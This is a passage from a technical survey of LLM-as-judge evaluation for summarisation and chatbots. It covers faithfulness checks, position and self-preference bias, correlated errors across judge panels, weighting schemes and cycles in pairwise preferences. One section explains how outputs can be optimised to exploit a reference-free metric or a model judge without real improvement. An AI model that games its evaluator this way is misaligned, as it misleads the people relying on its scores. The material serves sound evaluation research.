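Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that an overall verdict hides important trade-offs. But the workers' overall rankings also favoured the human summaries, so better prose did not outweigh content here. Rating the four criteria first may have made the workers think harder about content. A second group that ranked the same summaries without rating the criteria would have tested this, but the study did not include one.

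All five models also judged the summaries with almost the same instructions. The researchers excluded each model's judgments of its own summaries and averaged the other judges' rankings. Human summaries won 70% to 95% of these comparisons and again led on informativeness and faithfulness. Liu and colleagues suggest that the win rates were higher because models apply the criteria more uniformly than people do. A simpler explanation is that the researchers averaged the models' rankings before counting wins, but counted each person's ranking separately. For example, if three people each independently prefer a summary 70% of the time, a majority will prefer it 78% of the time.

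Human summaries still scored higher than the models' after several changes to the experiment. Asking the models to list the main claims first, or to correct their own drafts, only slightly narrowed the human lead on faithfulness. The models might also have seen the published references in training, so the researchers commissioned 120 new human summaries, and the lead on content grew. On SciNews, the lead on informativeness was 0.18 points for the shortest third of papers and 0.54 for the longest third.

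The workers' agreement was high, from 0.70 to 0.84 on a common index, partly because of how they were selected. Only 167 of 787 applicants passed a test of how closely their ratings matched experts' ratings, and the researchers later excluded people whose ratings diverged too far from the others'. The models date from spring 2026, so later ones may do better.

### Why a 2023 study found the opposite

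Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their annotators preferred summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the human references on all five tasks tested. The tasks were summarising single news stories, groups of news stories, dialogue and computer code, and summarising across languages. For each task, two annotators compared summaries of 50 sources in pairs for overall quality.

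The question may have affected the result, since these annotators gave only an overall verdict. But the human summaries were different too. Pu and colleagues found that some references were incomplete or lacked fluency, as the SummEval experts had found with news references. The datasets and annotators also changed between 2023 and 2026, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the wording of the question mattered. Better models can't explain the reversal, because they should have made the human summaries win less often.

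Pu and colleagues also had annotators count the sentences with factual errors. In summaries of groups of news stories, the annotators found 62 such sentences in the human references and 5 in GPT-4's summaries. In code summaries, they found 46 and 9. Most of the human errors, 73% for news and 89% for code, were claims that did not appear in the source. These claims may be invented, or they may be true background that the writer added.

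### Checking claims against the source

The Mill Bridge example showed that a judge needs the source to detect a false statement. *FineSurE* (2024) describes a procedure for checking a summary against its source. A language model reads the source, assigns each sentence of the summary to one of nine categories ("no error" and various types of error), and gives a short reason. The faithfulness score is the share of sentences without a factual error. The model then matches the summary against a list of key facts, which gives completeness and conciseness scores like CREAM's.

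*UniSumEval* (2024) had people label summaries on the same three criteria, on the grounds that coherence and relevance are too ambiguous for detailed evaluation. An evaluator can check a count of false sentences more easily than a relevance score of 4.

Suppose a meeting has eight key facts and two summarisers each write a five-sentence summary. Summary P has no errors but contains only four of the facts. Summary Q contains six but includes one false sentence.

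| | Summary P | Summary Q |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 5/5, or 100% | 4/5, or 80% |
| Completeness | 4/8, or 50% | 6/8, or 75% |
| Conciseness | 4/5, or 80% | 4/5, or 80% |

Completeness and conciseness scores cannot replace the faithfulness score. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026) points out that matching key facts does not directly test whether a summary is consistent with its source. CREAM scores only completeness and conciseness, and its list of facts can include made-up ones.

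The evaluator must also decide whether a true statement that isn't in the source counts as an error. Liu and colleagues ran four automatic fact-checkers that split each summary into claims and looked for evidence in the source and on the web. Human summaries scored an average of 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the models' on a scale from 0 to 1. But all four checkers ran on GPT-5.4, so they could make the same mistakes.

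When the researchers restricted the checkers to the source, human summaries stayed about 0.06 ahead on four datasets. On SciNews they scored 0.689, below the models' average of 0.741. Journalists who explain research to the public often add background that the paper leaves out, which counts as unsupported in a check against the source alone. Such a check suits meeting minutes, where anything the transcript doesn't support is suspect, but a judge of popular science also needs outside evidence.

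These scores are not error rates, because a checker can miss the relevant passage in a long novel or law. Even on the other four datasets, the checkers failed to find support in the source for 15% to 20% of what people wrote, though some of those claims are probably wrong. Giving a model the source does not guarantee a reliable check. GPT-4o's error reports on meeting summaries, for example, hardly correlated with human judgments.

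### A reference-free metric as a text generator

In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth argue that access to the source cannot fully solve the problem. A summariser can be described as a function θ(x, y) that scores a possible summary y of a source x, and a search for the highest-scoring summary. A reference-free metric M(x, y) takes the same inputs, so a search could also find the summary that maximises M. A metric that uses a gold reference has a third input, which the summariser lacks when it writes.

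If a metric can be used to find the output it scores highest, a developer can raise a system's score by searching for that output, without improving the system. The same argument explains why such metrics give higher scores to systems similar to themselves and can give lower scores to better text.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth showed this with two translation metrics and QuestEval, a question-answering metric for summaries. For COMET-QE, one of the translation metrics, they had a system produce several candidate translations and kept the one with the highest score. This raised the best German-to-English score from 0.347 to 0.478. For QuestEval, they built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever source sentence raised the score most. Their outputs beat every competing system on the metric they had optimised, but were often average or worse on metrics that use references.

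An automatic metric can score a mistranslation above a correct translation. The German word *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover". A human translator wrote that a man "only has quite a hangover", which scored −1.6 on the metric Prism-src. A translation optimised for that metric read "he has only one powerful cat" and scored −0.4, which is better. Prism-src measures the probability that its own translation model assigns to a text, so it can give high scores to that model's mistakes.

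They also found that scoring a system with a reference-free metric gave similar results to comparing the system's output with the metric's ideal output. The system scores from the two methods had average Pearson correlations of 0.88 to 0.95, depending on the metric.

The evidence of bias against human-written text is weaker for summaries. Nearly every system outscored the human references on QuestEval, but those references came from CNN/DailyMail, where experts had rated some systems above them, so some systems may have deserved their higher scores. Also, no people judged the optimised outputs, so the evidence that quality had not improved came only from reference-based metrics.

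The mathematical argument proves less than it may seem to, because any judge who scores summaries consistently has a favourite, and a perfect judge's favourite would be the best summary. The danger is that an imperfect judge makes systematic mistakes that a system can share or exploit.

### How far this applies to present judges

Optimising for the judge is still a risk. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that generate several translations and choose one with a quality metric. They planned to replace this ranking with one based on human evaluation. A developer who tries 50 prompts and keeps the one a model judge likes best creates the same problem in summarisation. Pairwise comparison does not prevent this, because the developer can optimise the win rate instead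 of a score.

The evidence on favouritism is mixed. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) re-examined four earlier studies that had found judges favouring their own outputs. They took cases where a judge's own output was the worse of two, then replaced it with another model's output that was also worse. A judge that votes for either poor output equally often is making mistakes rather than favouring itself. On average, such mistakes explained 89.6% of the apparent favouritism.

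No self-preference remained on news summaries. GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles an average vote of 49%, compared with about 67% for other models' worse summaries. Some judges favoured their own outputs on other tasks, such as translation and following instructions. The summary tests used only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with 59 to 173 examples each, and GPT-5 labelled which summaries were worse.

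This method also can't detect a preference for machine-written text in general. If GPT-4 favours a style that many models share, its own output and the replacement will both benefit, and the comparison will cancel out that preference. Deutsch, Dror and Roth were concerned about this kind of similarity.

More recent models may still favour themselves when they score summaries. When Liu and colleagues included each model's scores for its own summaries, the human lead over Claude on faithfulness fell from 0.49 to 0.26 points. Claude was only one of five judges, so it must have treated its own summaries about 1.15 points more favourably than the other judges did on average, though part of this could be general leniency.

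Liu and colleagues emphasise coherence and conciseness because including these verdicts put some models ahead of the human summaries only on those two criteria. But the effect was largest on faithfulness, where the human lead shrank by an average of 0.14 points, compared with 0.06 to 0.08 on the other criteria, so checking facts does not remove the need for an independent judge. The direction of the effect can also vary by model. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated its own summaries and Llama 3.1 70B underrated its own.

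Bias against human writing does not seem to have carried over in the same form to Liu and colleagues' judges. Given the source and explicit criteria, the judges clearly preferred the human summaries, which QuestEval had ranked at the bottom. A bias might still have weakened that preference.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth accept that references have no obvious benefit for checking faithfulness or fluency, though they would use even these checks only for diagnosis. Good references can be worth using for other purposes. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie et al. (2025) found that large language models ranked whole translation systems well, but that basic metrics with references did better on individual passages.

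### Comparing on one criterion at a time

Supporters of pairwise comparison can accept most of this. They can put the source in the prompt and ask which summary is more faithful, then ask separately which is more complete. *CriterAlign* (2026) describes such a method for code. A model compares two answers on each criterion, and the program discards verdicts that change when the answers are swapped.

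Judging each criterion separately takes more calls. Ten systems form 45 pairs, so comparing every pair in both orders takes 90 calls per article for one overall verdict, or 360 for separate verdicts on four criteria. Scoring each summary on its own against the same criteria takes 40 calls. A judge could answer all four questions in one call, but its verdict on one criterion might then influence the others.

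Asking a model about each criterion separately may not produce independent judgments. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) altered texts in 18 ways, each meant to damage a particular quality, and found that models confused the criteria. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), Llama 3 ranked summaries of computer code on five criteria. Four of the rankings correlated with the overall ranking at 0.88 to 0.92, while conciseness correlated at only 0.40. Good summaries may be good in several ways at once, but those four questions added little to the overall result.

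Separate criteria can help a small model. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), Llama 3 8B judged the relevance of search results by separate criteria. The resulting ranking of search systems had a higher Spearman correlation with the human ranking than any other entry's in a public competition.

Once the judge has answered each question, someone has to decide how much each answer counts. In the meeting example, Summary Q wins if the three scores have equal weight, with an average of 78% against 77% for P. If faithfulness counts double, P wins by 83% to 79%. Choosing the summary that leads on more criteria avoids explicit weights, but it can create cycles.

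*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) sets the weights by having a model decide which criterion in each pair matters more for the task. The more important one gets a fixed ratio α over the other, and the table of these ratios is converted into weights. The designer's choice of α can change the winner even when the model's order of importance stays the same. Suppose the model puts faithfulness first, completeness second and conciseness third. Summary P wins when α is 2, which gives weights of 49%, 31% and 20% under the standard conversion, but Summary Q wins when α is 1.2.

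Another option is to apply the criteria in a strict order of priority. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, compare two responses on faithfulness first, on completeness only if they are equally faithful, and on conciseness only if they are also equally complete. They built 2,000 pairs to test whether judges could apply this rule to summaries and to answers based on supplied documents. The best judge at the time, OpenAI's o1, chose the right response in both presentation orders on only 55% of pairs, where random choices would achieve 25%.

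Ranking the criteria in a strict order removes the need for weights, but it can give absurd results if the judge treats every small error as a difference in faithfulness. A thorough summary with one wrong date would then lose to an accurate one that leaves out the meeting's main decision.

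## Whether judges agree with themselves and with one another

Comparing, scoring and judging by criterion all assume that the same texts will get roughly the same verdict each time. An evaluator can test this without any human verdicts, in three ways:

- Swap the order of the two summaries in the prompt.
- Ask the same judge the same question again.
- Give the same pair to a different judge.

A judge can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and a judge that does well on all of them can still be wrong.

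### Swapping the order

Suppose a judge without position bias picks Summary A over Summary B 60% of the time. The table compares this judge with two others that have the same underlying preference but also favour whichever summary comes first.

| Judge | Picks A when A is first | Picks A when B is first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mild bias | 70% | 50% | 60% |
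| Strong bias | 97% | 7% | 52% |

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and average, as *Who can we trust?* does:

p′ = ½ × (p_AB + (1 − p_BA))

Here p_AB is the judge's probability of picking A when A comes first, and p_BA is its probability of picking B when B comes first. The mild bias adds 10 percentage points to whichever summary comes first, so it cancels exactly when the two orders are averaged. The strong bias can't cancel exactly because no probability can exceed 100%. It adds 37 percentage points to A's chances but 53 to B's, so the average is close to a tie and A's lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 14.

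The average still favours A, but the evaluator would need about five times as many articles to show this as they would with the mildly biased judge. If the judge gives only verdicts, evaluators often count a pair as a tie when the two orders produce different winners. With the strongly biased judge, about nine pairs in ten would then count as ties.

Current judges are much more consistent than that. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders. The models gave the same result both times on 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs. Soumik, in *Judging the Judges*, found a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges from four companies. Their style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. A judge with a small average position bias can still change many verdicts when the order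 is swapped, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

### Asking the same question again

Han and Kim also had each model judge 500 of the pairs two more times, again in both orders. The table shows how often all three results matched and how closely each judge's ranking of nine chatbots agreed with the ranking from human votes.

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Same result all three times | Kendall's correlation with human ranking |
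|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 86.8% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.0% | 94.2% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 80.7% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.8% | 100% | 0.89 |

Flash-Lite always gave the same result when a comparison was repeated, partly because of its temperature setting. The researchers ran Flash-Lite and Haiku at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word almost every time. They could not set the temperature of the other three models. Repeating a comparison with Flash-Lite therefore adds no information, although it gave a different result on 14% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

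Neither kind of consistency reliably predicts agreement with people. Opus's judgments changed least when the order of the two texts was swapped, but its ranking was further from the human ranking than Haiku's was.

### Which errors average out

Random errors mostly cancel out over many articles, but they make the leader's margin look smaller. Suppose System P writes the better summary on 70% of articles, and a judge picks the worse summary on a random fifth of articles. P's expected win rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%.

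A judge's consistent preference for one system's style can reverse the ranking. If a judge makes no random errors but likes System Q's style enough to switch its verdict from P to Q on 30 of every 100 articles, P's win rate falls from 70% to 40%. Showing each pair of summaries in both orders doesn't correct this, because Q's style is the same in either position.

In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that judges can favour an answer because of its language. They gave seven judges a right and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. For all but one of the judges, they averaged the results over both orders of the answers. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English. When the question was in the other language, some judges still favoured English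 and others favoured the other language. A preference for English could benefit a summariser that sometimes writes in English when given a French document.

### Replacing the judge

Repeating a comparison with the same judge won't reveal a consistent bias, but using a different judge might, because it may not share the bias. Evaluators without human verdicts therefore often repeat a comparison with a model from another company. Han and Kim tested how useful this check is.

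Han and Kim used 4,000 votes, excluding ties, that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between April and July 2025. The votes covered 33 pairs drawn from nine chatbots. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main verdicts, although they dropped a sixth judge after seeing some results, for what they describe as a logistical reason. They then fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to the human votes and one to each judge's verdicts.

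The median Kendall's correlation with the human ranking was 0.67, lower than the predicted value of above 0.8. Haiku and Flash-Lite each put only two of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order. Opus and Sonnet each got six wrong, and Luna got 15 wrong.

Han and Kim next counted how many of the 23 pairs with a statistically clear winner in the human votes each judge could also decide, and how often it chose the same winner as people. They tested agreement between different companies' models using only the three cheapest models.

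| Judge or judges | Pairs with a clear winner, out of 23 | Same winner as people |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Sonnet | 19 | 17 |
| Opus | 17 | 15 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Majority of all five | 21 | 20 |

Checking Haiku and Flash-Lite against each other removed no errors, because both made the same single mistake. Luna was right half the time on its own, and adding a second judge removed all but one of its wrong conclusions but left 15 of the 23 comparisons undecided. An evaluator without human votes couldn't tell which case applied, since agreement between two judges looks the same in both. A small set of human verdicts would have shown Luna's unreliability much more directly.

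Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, and Han and Kim can't say whether that setting or the model itself caused its poor results. The setting alone doesn't explain them, because Haiku also ran without reasoning and was one of the two best judges. More verdicts wouldn't have helped much. On 16 of the 23 pairs where human win rates were furthest from 50%, Luna's verdicts didn't reliably identify the winner people preferred, even in the largest samples tested, with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

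These results concern chatbot answers, and the votes record which answers visitors liked, not necessarily which were correct. Accuracy may have affected the two larger Claude models' judgments more than it affected visitors' votes, but the study can't test that.

### The gap in rating points

The JudgeArena ratings that Lushtaku and colleagues calculated for 20 chatbots differed from human ratings by 54 points on average, and a 54-point gap between two systems corresponds to a 58% win rate. If two systems were equal but one was rated 54 points too high and the other 54 points too low, the higher-rated one would appear to have a 65% win rate.

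Some of the difference is due to chance, because each chatbot took part in about 200 battles, and a rating based on that many win-or-lose verdicts has a standard error of about 25 points. The remaining error would matter little for systems 300 points apart.

One model, Gemma 4 31B, produced all the ratings in that test. In a separate test, Lushtaku and colleagues gave seven models the same prompt, and the Spearman correlations with the human ranking ranged from 0.67 to 0.78. Every correlation had an uncertainty interval running from below 0.5 to about 0.9, so the twenty closely matched chatbots were too few to show which judge was best.

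### Whether judges favour their own company's models

Evaluators worry about self-preference, a judge's steady tendency to favour its own text. In 2024, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* reported this in leading models that judged summaries. When the researchers trained models to become better or worse at recognising their own text, self-preference changed with that ability, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause. In some pairwise tests, swapping the summaries' authorship labels also reversed the preference.

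The difficulty is that a good writer deserves to win. If a model picks its own summaries 70% of the time, they may simply be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that the usual measures mix the two, and several groups have tried to separate them:

- Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to allow for real differences in quality among the outputs that nine judges scored.
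- Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of equal quality and found that stronger models often favoured themselves more.
- Roytburg and colleagues, who replaced a judge's poor outputs with equally poor ones from other models, found that only 51% of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

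Arena tested twelve newer judge models against its own human votes in *Self-Preference of AI Judges*, a post of 30 September 2026. The models judged 1,460 English battles from that year. According to Han and Kim's summary, most of them favoured their own answers and those of related models more than the human voters did.

Han and Kim's own data suggest a more complicated picture. They calculated how many percentage points more often each judge favoured a company's chatbots than the voters did:

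| Judge (company) | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Sonnet (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Haiku (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Han and Kim conclude that Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favour chatbots from their own companies. This is doubtful for Flash-Lite because Haiku, which comes from a different company, has almost the same preferences, including a strong one for Google. Voters had put Google's and OpenAI's chatbots in the top four places and the three Claude models last. A judge that shared the voters' taste but made fewer random choices would widen those gaps, so it would appear to favour Google regardless of who built it.

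That explanation can't apply to Opus and Sonnet, which favoured Claude models that voters had ranked last. But Luna, which OpenAI built, favoured them even more. Claude's answers may have some quality that several judges favour and Arena's voters don't. Luna's preference probably also explains much of its poor ranking of the chatbots, since it moved up the three that people had ranked lowest.

A judge might favour related models even if it doesn't favour itself. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges favoured "student" models trained on the output of a "teacher" model related to the judge. They consider this bias harder to detect than others. But Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges of short stories favoured their own model family only slightly.

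An evaluator can avoid the question by choosing a judge unrelated to any of the systems, but this isn't always practical. In Han and Kim's sample, leaving out every battle that involved the judge's own company would have removed 31% to 63% of the data.

### How many opinions a panel contains

Taking a majority vote among several judges should help if their mistakes are unrelated. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, but only 70% if they all make the same mistakes.

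In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured where real panels fall between these extremes. The nine judges came from seven companies and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct.

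The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine judges count as nine. If all the judges err on exactly the same questions, φ is 1 and they count as one. The measured value was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. However many judges of this kind an evaluator adds, the total can't exceed 1/φ, which is about 2.6.

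Choosing judges from different companies did little to make their errors less alike. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the judges came from different companies, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. The panel was unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9.1% of them. Judges whose errors were independent would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

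Some of these questions were ambiguous, so a judge that disagrees with 51 out of 100 people hasn't clearly made an error. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. On the answer pairs in RewardBench, they were worth 1.99. The majority vote was right 92.7% of the time on those pairs, and the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time, but an evaluator needs some correct answers to find out which judge is best. Kohli didn't test summaries.

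Arena's twelve judges also seem to have had much in common, since they agreed with each other far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Some of this disagreement arises because individual voters are erratic. When Lushtaku and colleagues judged 200 battles themselves, their agreement with the original voters had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If ties are left out and each answer wins half the time, 60.6% agreement is a kappa of 0.21. A unanimous panel may therefore agree with a random voter about as often as another person would, though the two sets of battles were different and the unanimous ones were probably easier.

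Han and Kim's three cheapest judges all disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of battles, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. Han and Kim also can't tell how much of this comes from bias that the judges share and how much from voters making odd choices.

### Giving better judges more weight

The reliability parameter that *Who can we trust?* adds to the Bradley–Terry model divides the gap between two summaries. Judge k prefers summary i to summary j with probability

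1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j)/σ_k)

where s is a summary's strength and σ_k is how noisy the judge is. If two summaries differ in strength by 1, a judge with a σ of 0.5 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a judge with a σ of 2 picks it 62% of the time. Verdicts from a noisy judge therefore have less influence on the ranking.

The researchers tested this on SummEval with eight small models as judges. They used each verdict either as a plain win or loss, or as a graded one, meaning the probability that the judge gave to each choice. These are the average summary-level Spearman correlations with the human ratings:

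| | Win or lose | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B alone, the best single judge | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| All eight judges, equal weight | 0.473 | 0.494 |
| All eight judges, weighted by estimated noise | 0.483 | 0.505 |

Graded verdicts contain more information than plain wins and losses, but plain wins and losses worked better for six of the eight judges when each was used alone. A small model's probabilities often contradict one another, and keeping only the winner removes some of that noise. Pooling all eight judges averaged out much of the noise, and graded verdicts then worked better.

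The weights improved the panel, but only enough to match Gemma. On coherence, Gemma alone reached 0.61 to 0.62, against 0.57 for the weighted panel. The weights mainly help an evaluator who doesn't know which judge is good, since the estimated weights correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge agreed with people. However, the method needs the judge's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

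A single noise value per judge also can't represent two competent judges who value different qualities. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three judges compare two pieces of code. Answer A is correct but terse, and answer B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A 62% of the time, while two general judges prefer it only 15% of the time. With equal numbers of verdicts from each judge, A wins 31% overall, and collecting more verdicts only makes B's win look more certain.

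Their model splits each judge's preference into a part that follows the panel's shared ranking and a part that is the judge's own steady leaning:

log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = γ_k(μ_i − μ_j) + (d_ki − d_kj)

Here μ is an item's strength in the shared ranking, γ_k is how strongly judge k follows that ranking, and d_ki is judge k's particular liking for item i. In the coding example, the shared ranking still puts B first, but the fitted model also shows that the expert disagrees. The evaluator needs information from outside the model to know that the expert is the judge to trust.

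Yu and colleagues also added a heavily biased judge to four real collections of verdicts, where it contributed about as many verdicts as all the original judges combined. On Chatbot Arena, the correlation between the rankings before and after this addition was 0.17 with their model and 0.03 with ordinary Bradley–Terry. On UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers, it was 0.62 with their model and −0.26 with Bradley–Terry. On the fourth collection, it was about −0.33 with both methods.

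## Whether preferences are transitive enough for a single ranking

A rating gives each system a single score, which puts all the systems in one order. If a judge prefers summariser A to B, B to C and C to A, no single order can represent those preferences, and whichever system ranks first will have lost to one of the others. Language model judges produce such cycles. Some occur by chance, so the evaluator needs to know how many to expect by chance before deciding whether a single ranking makes sense.

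### What transitivity requires

Transitivity can be a property of single verdicts or of win rates, and for win rates there are stricter and looser versions:

- Transitivity of single verdicts: if a judge picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C.
- Weak stochastic transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time.
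- Strong stochastic transitivity: under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C.
- The Bradley–Terry condition: the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus the log-odds of B beating C.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. As with the three summarisers rated earlier, the Bradley–Terry condition then requires A to beat C 69% of the time. Other win rates satisfy only some of the conditions:

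| A's win rate against C | Weak | Strong | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | no | no | no |
| 55% | yes | no | no |
| 65% | yes | yes | no |
| 69% | yes | yes | yes |

Weak stochastic transitivity is enough to rank systems. Strong stochastic transitivity matters when evaluators compare every system with a single fixed opponent, called an anchor, because it guarantees that every anchor gives the same order. In the 55% row, A beats B, but B does better than A against C, so an evaluator who used C as the anchor would rank B above A. Ratings can predict how often one system will beat another only if the Bradley–Terry condition holds.

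### How many cycles to expect from chance

Even when the Bradley–Terry condition holds exactly, the weaker system wins some comparisons, and these upsets can produce cycles. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that three systems form a cycle on one article is

P(cycle) = p_AB × p_BC × p_CA + p_BA × p_CB × p_AC

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. The first term is the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the second is the chance of the same cycle in reverse. With the win rates of 60%, 60% and 69%, each term is 0.111, so the judge will produce cycles in 22% of triples (sets of three).

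| Win rate of A over B and of B over C | Predicted win rate of A over C | Expected share of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 69% | 22% |
| 75% | 90% | 11% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 2% |

The first row describes a judge that flips a coin. Two of the eight possible outcomes of three verdicts are cycles, so this judge produces a cycle 25% of the time. A cycle rate of 22% is close to guessing for any one article, but the ranking over many articles can still be stable.

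A low rate doesn't prove that a judge is good. One that always picked the longer summary would never produce a cycle.

The two terms in the formula are always equal under the Bradley–Terry model. Evaluators can therefore detect cycles that don't come from chance by counting, over many articles, how often A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and how often all three results are reversed. A large excess in one direction is evidence against the model, even if the systems' strengths vary from article to article.

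### Where real cycles come from

Suppose a judge ranks three summaries of a meeting differently on each of three criteria:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Completeness | B | C | A |
| Readability | C | A | B |

A judge that picks whichever summary is better on at least two of three criteria can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for majority voting in 1785. Repeating the comparisons won't remove the cycle, because it comes from the judge's rule and not from mistakes in applying it. If three systems' summaries always followed this pattern, each system would always beat one rival and always lose to the other. Bradley–Terry would rate all three equal and predict a 50% win rate for every pair, even though the same system in each pair always wins. A judge that added up each summary's scores with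 fixed weights would avoid the cycle, because the totals can always be put in order.

Systems can form a cycle overall even when the judge's preferences are transitive on every article. If the judge ranks three systems A, B, C on a third of the articles, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two thirds of the articles. Evaluators therefore have to check for cycles both within individual articles and in the overall results.

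### Cycles on single instructions

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for both kinds of non-transitivity in AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions for chatbots. AlpacaEval normally compares every model with a single baseline, GPT-4-Turbo, but they compared 20 models with one another. The judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both long superseded. They showed each judge every pair of answers twice in each order and averaged the probabilities it gave each answer.

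Xu and colleagues reported violations of transitivity on 4% to 8% of instructions for GPT-4-Turbo and on 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These rates aren't comparable to the 25% expected from a judge that picks each winner by coin flip, because most of the violations involve ties. The study treated a pair as tied when the average probability was between 47.5% and 52.5%, and it counted cases such as A beating B, B beating C and A tying with C as violations. With three possible results per pair, 14 of the 27 combinations are violations, so a judge that chose at random between a win, a loss and a tie would have a rate of 52%.

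An appendix gives the rates without the tie rule, which can be compared with 25%:

| AlpacaEval scores of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties counted | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| 51.3%, 26.5%, 25.6% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| 29.7%, 26.5%, 14.7% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
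| 26.5%, 25.6%, 22.1% | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Both judges produce cycles at rates far below 25%, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's low rate is not evidence of good judgment. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers changed its preference for at least one of the three pairs, and averaging the two orders left most preferences close to 50%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the small remaining differences came from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and a fixed bias doesn't produce cycles.

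With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common among the three models with the closest scores, as the Bradley–Terry model would predict. In that group, 23 of the 805 instructions produced a cycle, and on 22 of them, swapping the order of the answers changed at least one verdict. The remaining cycle was the only one among the 217 instructions where the order affected none of the three verdicts. Xu and colleagues attribute cycles partly to the judge's own reasoning, which they compare to rock-paper-scissors, but for this group of models only that one instruction is evidence for their explanation.

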